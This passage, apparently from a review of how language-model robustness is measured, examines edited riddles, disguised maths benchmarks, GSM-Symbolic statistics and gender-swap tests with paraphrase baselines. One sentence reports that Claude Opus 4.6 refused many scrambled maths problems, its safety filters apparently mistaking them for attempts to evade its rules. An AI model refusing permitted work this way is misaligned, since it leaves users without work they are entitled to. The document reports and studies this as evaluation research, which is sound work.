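|---|---|---|
| Say that the wording is deliberate | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Ask it to describe the puzzle before solving it | It describes the original | It mentions the change |
| Make an edit that nobody could make by accident | It still gives the familiar answer | It answers the edited puzzle |
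| Hide the resemblance with new characters and objects | Large improvement | Large improvement |

Yan and colleagues ran an experiment of the kind in the top row when they told models that the edited puzzles were correct. This notice recovered only a small part of the models' lost performance. Even that part may overstate how much of the loss came from models assuming the edits were mistakes, because a notice can also make a model that was reciting a memorized answer read more carefully.

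Yan and colleagues tested 23 models and found that long reasoning helped little. On the edited puzzles, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without long reasoning, although they did better on the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored about the same with long reasoning as without it. A model that writes at length has many chances to notice a change, so this result fits recitation slightly better. Models that did well on the originals also tended to do well on the edits (correlation 0.72), so general ability still mattered, even if familiar solutions misled every model.

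Several of Ullman's edits would be very hard to make by accident, such as changing "basket" to "glass chest" and "box" to "transparent plastic box" in the same story, or adding a friend who advises Sam to ignore the label. GPT-3.5 still gave the familiar answer, which counts against the explanation that it took the edits for mistakes. A single changed word is more plausible as a mistake. In Fascendini and colleagues' riddle, the cowboy leaves on Monday instead of Friday, and someone who half remembers the riddle could easily write that.

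The finding that models did worse on edited versions of riddles they had memorized is less decisive than it looks, because a reader who knows a riddle well has more reason to think a different wording is a mistake. The comparison with humans has a similar weakness. Participants solved only half of the original riddles, so many participants had probably never heard them and couldn't have mistaken an edit for an error. A fairer comparison would use people who could repeat the originals from memory.

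Claude's comment about the "classic" task looks like recitation, since it doesn't mention the change. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* considers whether Claude had picked up a false association in training, but argues that the difference is trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. If that's right, Claude read the edited words correctly but failed to see that Adu would notice the flower. Written reasoning can't show which explanation is correct, because it isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

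Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined how Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, solves false-belief stories. Attention heads are parts of a model that pass information between words, and the researchers found a group of them that track whether a representation no longer matches the present state of the world. The same pattern appeared in stories about outdated photographs and in tasks that use no natural language.

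The model used a mechanism that also works on very different material, which is evidence against pure recitation of a story. It doesn't show that the model would answer Ullman's edited questions correctly. When the containers are transparent, John's belief is out of date until he walks in and sees the cat. A model could detect the outdated belief and still fail to update it when he sees the cat.

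### Tests that are unnatural on purpose

Some tests abandon natural wording. Wang and colleagues added "and true is true" to the end of some sentences and random web addresses to others. They didn't ask people to check these items, because such additions can't change the right label. The wording is unnatural but its meaning is clear, so a changed answer shows that irrelevant text can affect the model, but not how often that would happen with text people actually write.

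The Robust Reasoning Benchmark goes much further. Golikov and colleagues disguised competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, from replacing words with their opposites to alternating the letters of two problems, and told the models how to undo the disguise. They used a program to confirm that the original could be recovered, so the intended answer was clear.

This design has an advantage over edited riddles. The model is told how the text was scrambled, so it has no reason to treat the strange wording as a mistake, and the familiar problem is the one it is meant to solve. But the test requires decoding as well as mathematics, so a failure could come from either.

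The results suggest that much of the drop in performance came from difficulty decoding the disguised text. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two of the open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. All the models did fairly well when the disguise replaced words, but the open models did much worse when it reordered the text or broke words into letters. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, and separating the letters breaks up the usual chunks.

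Two disguises that arrange the text in a grid show this. In the first, the text runs left to right and then right to left on alternate lines, so half the lines read normally. In the second, it runs down one column and up the next, which separates the letters of every word. On problems from 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the first grid and 65% with the second. Qwen3-30B scored 16% with the first and about 1% with the second. The mathematics was the same in both grids, so the difference in scores must come from reading the text.

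Other causes of failure are also unrelated to mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which Golikov and colleagues attribute to refusals. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes. A model that uses most of these tokens to decode a problem may have too few left to solve it.

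The researchers also gave models several ordinary problems in a row, with no decoding, and scored only the last. The open models still became less accurate, so a long stretch of earlier work seems enough to lower a model's accuracy, and decoding a grid produces such a stretch.

A tester could separate these causes by asking the model only to decode the problem, then giving it the decoded text in a new conversation. If the decoded text is wrong, the model failed at reading. If the text is right and the model solves it in the new conversation after failing the original test, it can do both tasks but has trouble doing them together. Only a failure on the correctly decoded problem, which is an ordinary question, would count against its mathematics.

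## Do chance and larger numbers explain the drops on GSM-Symbolic?

A drop on GSM-Symbolic is the difference between a model's score on 100 original questions and its average on edited versions of them. The average covers 5,000 answers, so luck in the choice of names and numbers has little effect on it. The score on the originals could easily have been a few points higher or lower if the same 100 stories had contained other names and numbers.

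Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, worked out how much difference this makes. They treated each answer as the toss of a biased coin that comes up right with probability p. The number of right answers to N questions then follows a binomial distribution, with variance

N × p × (1 − p)

For a model with p = 0.95 and 100 questions, the variance is 4.75, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 questions.

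The same model gives a confidence interval, a range of values of p that fit an observed score. Ivanova and colleagues used the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

Here p̂ is the observed share of right answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. GPT-4o got 95 of the 100 originals right, so p̂ is 0.95 and the formula gives (0.969 ± 0.047) / 1.038, an interval from 88.8% to 97.8%. A score three or four points below 95% would be well within that interval.

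### The spread between sets

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that accuracy varied so much among the 50 sets of edited questions. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that coin tossing would produce even more variation. For each of five models, the table compares the standard deviation that the binomial formula predicts with the one reported.

| Model | Average on edited questions | Predicted standard deviation | Reported standard deviation |
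|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Mathstral-7b | 74.0% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Phi-2 | 41.4% | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The best and worst of 50 random scores are usually about 4.5 standard deviations apart. For Phi-3.5-mini, chance alone would produce a gap of about 17 points, and the actual gap was about 15.

The predicted spread is too high because a single p ignores differences in difficulty between templates. If a model always solves some templates and never solves others, those templates add nothing to the spread. Ivanova and colleagues would have preferred a separate probability for each template, but they had only the published averages.

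The binomial formula also explains much of why scores varied more as Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses, which they took as a sign that matching patterns was getting harder. The term p(1 − p) is largest when accuracy, p, is 50%, so the spread should grow as accuracy falls towards that level. When Gemma2-27b-it fell from 88.3% to 63.4%, its predicted standard deviation rose from 3.2 to 4.8, and the reported one rose from 2.6 to 4.1. The fit is worse for Phi-2, whose spread grew slightly as its accuracy fell from 41% to 23%, when it should have shrunk.

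### Is the average drop larger than chance would produce?

Ivanova and colleagues then compared each model's two scores with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large if the true accuracies were equal. They counted a difference as significant if this probability, the p-value, was below 5%. Three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) did significantly worse on the edited questions, and one (the base Llama3-8b) did significantly better.

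Two of those four results are probably errors in the published table, where the base and instruction-tuned forms of five models have identical averages on the edited questions. When Długosz and colleagues reran the models, their result for the tuned form was much closer to the published average in all five pairs. The base Gemma-7b, for example, scored 47.7% on the edited questions, almost the same as its 48.0% on the originals. The published figure was 25.6%. The base Llama3-8b scored 47.4%, compared with a published 74.6%. Excluding the two probable errors leaves two models with significant drops, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1.

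The other results don't rule out a loss of accuracy in the remaining models. If a model's true accuracy fell from 88% to 82%, which is about the size of most of the disputed drops, a test with only 100 original questions would miss the fall more often than not.

To test for a general decline, Ivanova and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the falls outweigh the rises. Related models tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers used only one model from each of seven families. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest, which they called weak evidence of a decline. With distractor clauses, every model did worse, so the p-value was 0.016 in both groups, the lowest possible with seven models. Chance therefore can't explain those drops, though ambiguity may have contributed to them.

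### A template with larger numbers

Even a real decline could have a mundane cause, such as harder arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues looked at the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed. In it, a woman gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls. Given the new total number of toys, the model has to work out how many balls were in the tube.

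| Quantity | Original value | Range in GSM-Symbolic | Range Ivanova and colleagues proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 | 4–40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
| Total toys | 62 | 100–500 | 10–100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 | 4–40 |

The template can't produce the original question, because the original total and answer are both below the permitted ranges. Nearly every edited version has larger numbers than the original.

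To estimate the effect, the researchers gave two models plain sums such as 147 + 562 and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from the number of digits and carries. They then multiplied the predicted accuracies for the three operations in the toy problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance of getting all three right was 86.6% with the proposed ranges and 82.1% with those in GSM-Symbolic. Arithmetic alone would therefore lower its accuracy by 4.5 points on this template, not far from the 5.9 points it lost on the whole test. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimated drop was only 0.8 points.

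The estimate for Phi-3.5-mini probably overstates how often the model gets small sums wrong. The fitted curve implies that it gets about 3% of single-digit additions wrong and would complete the arithmetic in the original toy problem only 87% of the time. Yet it solved 88% of the original questions, where other kinds of mistakes also lowered the score. But plain sums may be easier than the same sums in a story. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that arithmetic accuracy fell significantly when the calculation was part of a word problem.

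Długosz and colleagues print an answer that shows how hard such errors can be to classify. In one version of the toy problem, there are 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the new total is 238, so the tube held 90 balls. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80 and answered that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is in the arithmetic, but the second is in setting up the subtraction backwards.

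Harder arithmetic could also explain why scores fell more when the numbers changed than when only the names changed, a pattern that Mirzadeh and colleagues linked to contamination.

### The reply from the makers of GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered both objections in the appendices to a later version of their paper. On arithmetic, they granted that the edited questions have more three-digit answers and fewer short ones. But they found that Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium added and subtracted numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, so they thought the change was harmless.

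Arithmetic errors could still explain part of Gemma2-9b-it's drop, even though their check found that 98.9% of the equations in its solutions were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a solution has four equations and any error spoils it, 95.7% of solutions would be free of arithmetic errors on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. That difference of 2.3 points would be a noticeable part of the model's drop, which was 7.9 points in the original study and 3.4 when Długosz and colleagues repeated it. The check is stronger evidence against an arithmetic explanation on the hardest version of the test, which has two added clauses. The model got 97.1% of the equations right on that version, so even among solutions with eight equations, 79% should be free of arithmetic errors, but it solved only 41.8% of the problems.

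Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 set scores differs from a fixed number, the score on the original questions. Nearly all the drops they tested were significant. This result depends on treating the original score as exact. Phi-3.5-mini's 50 scores average 82.1%, about 12 standard errors below its original score of 88%. But the Wilson interval for 88 right answers out of 100 runs from 80% to 93%, which includes 82.1%.

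A fairer test would be to treat the originals as a 51st set and compare their score with those of the other 50. This compares the same 100 templates throughout and doesn't require modeling answers as coin tosses. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.7 standard deviations above its average, which is high but not remarkable. Of the 15 models whose entries are not in doubt, five have original scores at least two standard deviations above their average, while chance would produce fewer than one. But all 15 models answered the same originals, so their results aren't independent.

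### Is a true reasoner right always or never?

More fundamentally, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a binomial distribution is the wrong description of reasoning. They imagine a student who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the student scores 50% every time. A solver with a 50% chance of getting each problem right would have the same average, but its score would vary. They argue that a solver who understands a question gets it right in every version, so scores should not vary.

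They concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. This concession goes slightly further than the critics' own claim, since Ivanova and colleagues did find a few significant drops.

The example of the student is a good objection to using one probability for every question. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that models were far more consistent across rewordings of the same question than a random baseline, which fits the idea that a model finds some questions reliably easy and others reliably hard. But even people don't always or never answer a given question correctly, so that standard is too strict for models.

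Even rare slips would cause visible variation in scores on a test of this design. The three people in Li and colleagues' study missed about 3% of GSM8K problems. If someone missed 3% at random, their best and worst scores across 50 sets would typically be about seven points apart. GPT-4o's best and worst scores were also about seven points apart, at roughly 98% and 91%.

For each model, Długosz and colleagues calculated the percentage of templates on which it was always right or always wrong across the original and its 50 edited versions. An ideal reasoner would score 100%. The models ranged from 10% for the base Gemma-7b to 56% for Gemma-2-27b-it. If Gemma-2-27b-it had an independent chance of getting each version right, equal to its average accuracy, it would score about 0.1%, so a single probability describes it very badly. But a person who slipped at random on 1% of problems would get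 all 51 versions right for only 60% of the templates (0.99⁵¹). A score below 100% therefore doesn't distinguish a poor reasoner from a good one who occasionally slips.

Models can slip too, even though all but the o1 models always gave the same answer to the same text. Changing a name or number makes a new text, and a model may slip on one version and not the other. The o1 models could give different answers even when the text stayed the same. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests in which models use software tools, reports that simply rerunning three models changed the result on 0.7% to 2.7% of items.

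### A re-analysis with every answer

To compare each edited question with its own original, one needs the individual answers. Długosz and colleagues produced them for 20 of the 21 open models and analysed them with a mixed model, a statistical method for data that come in related groups. It estimates

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × E + u

where p is the chance of a right answer, and E is 0 for an original question and 1 for an edited one. The term u is the random effect, a separate allowance for how easy each template is for the language model. Without it, 50 failures on one hard template would count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. The quantity of interest is b, the effect of editing once the template's difficulty is accounted for. To see how uncertain b was, the researchers repeated the calculation 2,000 times with templates drawn at random from the 100.

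Editing had a significant effect on eight of the 20 models, and all eight did worse. With 20 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The researchers therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. Phi-3.5-mini's p-value rose from 0.013 to 0.25, and only the effect on Phi-2 remained significant.

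The other 19 models may also have been affected. All but one of the 20 scored lower on the edited questions, and the average drop was 5.3 points. If each model were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 19 or more would fall about once in 50,000 tries. The real probability is higher because many of the models are related and all of them answered the same original questions. Still, a general decline of a few points is more likely than none. With only one original per template, the data can't show which models it affected.

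The new scores also differ from those of 2024, by up to 22 points on the original questions and 27 on the edited ones. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the models had changed or that the prompts differed in small details. The largest gaps involve the base models whose entries in the original table are doubtful, so errors in that table are a simpler explanation for those gaps.

### How much of the drop comes from number size?

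Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger numbers beyond the toy template. They compared the whole numbers written as digits in the original and edited questions. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points lower in the edited questions. The shift is real, but the reported p-value (below 0.001) is too low because the test treats numbers from 50 versions of the same template as independent.

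They measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding their logarithms, so making one number ten times larger adds 1 to the total. In the apple problem, replacing 12 and 5 with 46 and 18 raises the total from 1.78 to 2.92. For Phi-2, each increase of 1 in the total multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76. If the model had an 80% chance of solving the original apple problem, it would have about a 75% chance with the new numbers.

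The table shows the eight models with significant drops. An odds ratio of 0.33 means that editing cut the odds of a right answer to a third, for example from 9:1 (90% accuracy) to 3:1 (75%).

| Model | Accuracy: original, edited | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0%, 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0%, 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
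| Gemma-2b | 19.0%, 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0%, 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0%, 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0%, 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0%, 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0%, 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Długosz and colleagues stress that four of the eight effects stop being significant, but judging by the odds ratios, number size seems to play a smaller role than this implies. On the method's logarithmic scale, number size accounts for about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, about two fifths for Mistral, about a fifth for Phi-2, Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it, and almost none for the others. Gemma-2b's effect hardly changed, but it was only just significant to begin with.

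The measure is crude, as its makers acknowledge. It leaves out fractions, decimals and words such as "half", and it does not account for whether the solver has to add or divide.

The drops that number size explains may not be due to arithmetic errors alone. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the numbers in GSM8K questions with values from six increasingly wide ranges and separated logical errors from arithmetic ones. Logical errors also became more common as the numbers grew, although the required steps stayed the same. Their widest ranges go far beyond those in GSM-Symbolic, but if larger numbers sometimes make a model choose the wrong steps, correcting for number size removes some of the failures that Mirzadeh and colleagues were looking for.

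### Other ways of asking

Długosz and colleagues next changed the solved examples at the start of the prompt for the eight affected models. One format reworded the solutions, and another set them out under headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. Two more formats asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran, and one of these used the same headings. The table gives accuracy on the original and edited questions for three of the models.

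| Format | Phi-2 | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in GSM-Symbolic | 60.0%, 39.7% | 87.0%, 79.4% | 55.0%, 47.4% |
| Reworded solutions | 45.0%, 37.0% | 73.0%, 72.8% | 21.0%, 16.6% |
| Solutions with headings | 63.0%, 46.0% | 77.0%, 76.2% | 16.0%, 13.2% |
| Program | 63.0%, 66.6% | 81.0%, 76.6% | 48.0%, 55.1% |
| Program with headings | 66.0%, 63.8% | 83.0%, 80.1% | 49.0%, 49.9% |

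For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the new formats. From such differences, the researchers drew up a profile of how each model might be failing:

- **Phi-2** struggles with arithmetic, since its drop disappears when a computer does the sums.
- **Gemma-2b** loses track of which number belongs to what. Its drop persisted with reworded solutions but not with headings, which help to keep the facts in order.
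- **Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B** rely on learned patterns. Number size doesn't explain their drops, which appear only in the familiar format.
- **Llama-3-8B** can't follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time. It often gave no answer at all.

Phi-2 is the only model whose drop remains after every correction, and if its profile is right, it was failing mainly at arithmetic. Its accuracy on the edited questions rose from 39.7% to 66.6% when it wrote programs. But Phi-2 left many questions blank only in the original format, so part of the improvement may come from giving an answer at all. Some of its errors were also not arithmetical. For example, when asked about a car hired from 3 PM to 9 PM, it kept doubling the hourly price through more than 40 hours of hire.

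The evidence for Gemma-2b's profile is weaker. Between the two formats, its score on the edited questions rose from 10.9% to 14.5%, while its score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%. Most of the change in the gap comes from nine fewer correct answers on the originals. Długosz and colleagues describe the profiles as hypotheses that need checking inside the models.

Choosing the eight models for their large drops causes a further problem, because a large drop is partly bad luck. Some of that luck would change in a new format, so the drops would tend to shrink even if the format made no difference. Running the other 12 models in the new formats would have shown how much shrinkage to expect.

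All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent, because the aim was to repeat the 2024 study. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which varies the meaning of GSM8K questions more widely, covers larger models. It reports drops of 1.1% to 4.8% for Grok 3, GPT-4.1 and three Llama models, significant for all but Grok 3. With its strictest filter on the edited questions, the drops were 12% to 14%. Larger models can lose accuracy too, but these edits change much more than the numbers, so the result is little evidence of whether number size or chance caused the drops on GSM-Symbolic.

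### Testing only the questions a model has solved

Editing only the questions that a model answered correctly produces a drop in accuracy even when the edit itself has no effect. Many tests do this, and it seems fair because a model can't lose an ability it never showed.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting any question right, and its errors are random. It solves about 900 of 1,000 questions. The tester keeps those 900, changes the names and asks again. The model still has a 90% chance on each, so it solves about 810. Its measured accuracy on the selected questions has fallen from 100% to 90%, although its ability is the same.

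The size of the false drop depends on how random the errors are. Suppose instead that the model always solves 800 of the questions and has an even chance on the other 200. It again solves 900 on the first attempt. On the second attempt, it solves the 800 easy ones and 50 of the 100 it had solved by chance, which is 850 out of 900, or 94.4%. If it either always or never solved each question, there would be no false drop.

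Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula that covers all these cases. They derived it for a different test, which edits a step in a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should, but it is a general identity:

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

C is 1 if the model got the original right, and A is 1 if it passes the edited version. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together, and Δ is the score on the selected items minus the score on all items. In the example with 800 easy questions, the covariance is 0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.04. Dividing by 0.9 gives 4.4 points, so the model scores 94.4% on the selected items and 90% on all items. In Pan and Pan's test, GLM-5.3 scored 7.4 points higher on the selected items than on all items. They recommend scoring every item where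 possible.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' standard for a true reasoner has the same problem. A model that makes random errors will fail it whether or not names affect the model's performance.

The opposite shift occurs on questions that a model got wrong. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares models within the same family question by question. Accuracy mostly fell on questions where it was high at first and mostly rose on questions where it was low. The study also found changes that this effect can't explain. For example, one model got worse at physics and another got worse at law.

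Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, selected questions in this way. They wanted to avoid the main objection to GSM-Symbolic by changing numbers without making them large. In one example, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the edited version has 30 friends and a fifth as many. The researchers started with the 1,885 of 2,000 GSM8K problems that the open model GPT-OSS-120B had solved. After automatic checks, 732 edited problems remained. The researchers gave these to three models and measured each model's drop from 100%.

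Only GPT-OSS had solved all 1,885 source problems. Gemma4 had solved 1,627 of the 2,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1 1,659, so neither can have solved all 1,885. From these totals we can calculate the lowest and highest accuracy each could have had on the source problems.

| Model | Accuracy on all 2,000 originals | Possible accuracy on the 1,885 source problems | Accuracy on edited problems | Reported drop |
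|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.3% | 100%, by selection | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 81.9–88.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma4 | 81.4% | 80.2–86.3% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |

Measured from these ranges, DeepSeek-R1's drop is between 1 and 7 points and Gemma4's is between 6 and 12. The real drops could be somewhat larger because the 732 problems that passed the checks may have been easier than the rest. For GPT-OSS, the false part of the drop depends on how random its errors are. If they were completely random, the model would have scored about 94.3% on a second attempt at the original problems, which would leave a drop of about 6 points.

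On MAWPS, a set of shorter problems, the method produces a drop even when the score rises. DeepSeek-R1 got 88.4% of the original problems right and 96.6% of the edited ones, but Barker and colleagues report a drop of 3.4 points because they measure from 100%. They warn that their figures are not accuracy on a random sample of problems, but this doesn't correct the starting point.

The GSM8K results still suggest that new numbers can lower a model's score by several points when the numbers stay small. Some of that drop may come from faulty edits, since only programs checked the final questions, or from long answers that were cut off. Barker and colleagues already have all three models' answers to the 732 original problems, so they could use each model's real starting score instead of 100%. For GPT-OSS, they would also need to rerun the original problems.

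## Does the edit test the feature it names?

Even when a drop is too large to be due to chance, testers still have to identify its cause. They usually attribute it to the feature they set out to change, such as a patient's gender or the direction of a gift. But they can change a feature of a text only by changing its words, and the model may be reacting to the new wording instead of the feature.

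Replacing "Ana" with "Mei" is meant to change only the name, but it can change other things too. The model may split "Mei" into a different number of tokens, and it has probably seen one name more often than the other in training. Such differences in frequency can affect performance. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) cites research in which some GPT models did arithmetic disproportionately well with numbers that were common in their training data. New numbers can also be larger than the old ones, as they were in GSM-Symbolic, and new wording can introduce new cues.

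In causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from associations, an intervention that bundles several changes is called a compound treatment. Suppose a trial tells people to exercise for an hour a day, and some swim while others run. If running hurts their knees and swimming doesn't, exercise has no single effect. Researchers can speak of one effect only if they assume that every version of the treatment has the same result, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance.

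In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that edits to a model's input break the assumption that changing a feature has one effect, however the change is made. A tester can change a patient from male to female by replacing "man" with "woman", changing the pronouns, or replacing "28M" with "28F". If the model's answer depends on which edit the tester chose, "the effect of gender" has no single value. The tester can narrow the claim to one exact edit, show that the effect is stable across many wordings, or, as Yang and colleagues do, compare the average effect with that of rewording alone.

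### The paraphrase baseline

Their first experiment used 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They kept questions about diagnosis and removed those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They then made two edited versions of each question. One swapped all the gendered words, and the other paraphrased a randomly chosen sentence.

| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
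|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Compared with the paraphrases, the gender edit changed the smaller model's answers on only about seven more questions out of 919, so the 14.9% is not strong evidence that gender affects its diagnoses. The larger model did react more to gender than to rewording, but by only 1.4 points.

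The comparison is fair only if both edits change about the same amount of text. Yang and colleagues showed this by paraphrasing patient descriptions to different degrees. When the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about whether the patient could manage at home for 6% of patients. When the paraphrase changed 60% of the tokens, the model changed its answer for 14% of patients.

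The researchers therefore matched each paraphrase to its targeted edit in size. A program calculated the tokens that the targeted edit inserted, deleted or replaced as a percentage of the original's length. GPT-5.2 then wrote paraphrases, with feedback on the percentage each one changed, until one came within half a percentage point of the target. If 50 attempts failed, the researchers used the closest one that didn't exceed the target. For example, one description is of a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Making her a man changes one of the 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

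A flip rate misses changes that don't alter the final answer. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities, using measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

P and Q are the model's probabilities for each answer k before and after the edit, and M is their average. The result is 0 if the probabilities didn't change and 1 if the model moved from certainty in one answer to certainty in another. The fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02.

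Each question has two divergences, one for the targeted edit and one for the paraphrase. A paired t-test checks whether the targeted edit's divergence is larger on average. A flip rate has only one value for the whole dataset, so the researchers resampled the questions with replacement at least 1,000 times and counted how often the targeted edit's flip rate no longer exceeded the paraphrase's.

### MedPerturb with a baseline

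The researchers applied this method to MedPerturb, a medical test that Gourabathina and colleagues published in 2025. It has 100 patient descriptions, with yes-or-no questions on whether the patient can manage at home, whether they need a visit and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests. Gourabathina and colleagues had concluded that changes in gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human experts.

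Yang and colleagues tested four edits: swapping gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain, and adding expressive language such as exclamations. They ran 120 tests, covering each edit with three questions, two Llama models and five measures. Only five results were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five involved expressive language and the smaller model.

The count of 120 overstates how thorough the result is, because the five measures assess the same answers. There were 24 separate effects, and the five significant results belong to two of them. The expressive edits were also far from minimal, changing a median of 53% of the tokens. Some of their matching paraphrases changed considerably less, which could slightly exaggerate the excess.

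Many more effects would have passed a weaker control. Yang and colleagues also asked each unedited question ten times to measure how much the answers varied without any edit. Fourteen of the 24 effects exceeded this variation, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference.

The method found so little that it might be unable to detect any effect. To check, the researchers swapped the patients' gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The models changed their answers for 87% and 96% of patients, and all five measures detected the change. The researchers also asked the same question after making patients one year older, an edit that should not affect the answer. For the smaller model, one measure found a barely significant difference (p = 0.046) and the other four found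 none.

### What a baseline can miss

A non-significant result doesn't prove that gender has no effect. On the 919 MedQA questions, the smaller model's excess was 0.8 points, and its p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +3 points. An excess of 3 points would matter to patients. The MedPerturb tests are even less sensitive. If the two edits led to different outcomes for 20 of the 100 patients, the flip-rate test would reliably detect only an excess of about 15 points or more.

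The paraphrases used as a baseline can also change the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a small change of wording can alter the emphasis of a medical case or make the patient seem more or less reliable. Such paraphrases make the baseline too high, which can hide a real effect.

Equal flip rates can also hide a bias in one direction. Suppose a model decides whether 100 patients need a visit. Rewording changes ten decisions, five each way. Making the female patients male also changes ten, but always from "no" to "yes". Both flip rates are 10%, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 tries.

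For such cases, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

Δ = β × d + ε

Here d is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for the reverse, Δ is the resulting change in the model's log-odds compared with the baseline, and ε is everything else. Random changes in both directions cancel out, so β measures only the part of the change that consistently depends on the direction of the swap.

In a test on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, where a bias was expected, Qwen3-32B had to choose each person's profession. Swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But β was −0.49, so making a biography female consistently moved the model away from "professor". If the model had been undecided, that shift would have lowered its probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few answers changed because the model usually favored one profession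 strongly.

Yang and colleagues re-analyzed DiscrimEval, where models make yes-or-no decisions about people with different profiles, using tests that ignored the direction of each change. None of the 14 profile changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, but changing a white man to a Black man raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers considered the regression a poor fit because each profile differed from a single reference. They did have the signed change for each profile and each paraphrase, though, and a paired test on those could show whether the average shift was a consistent preference.

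### Edits that break the solution method

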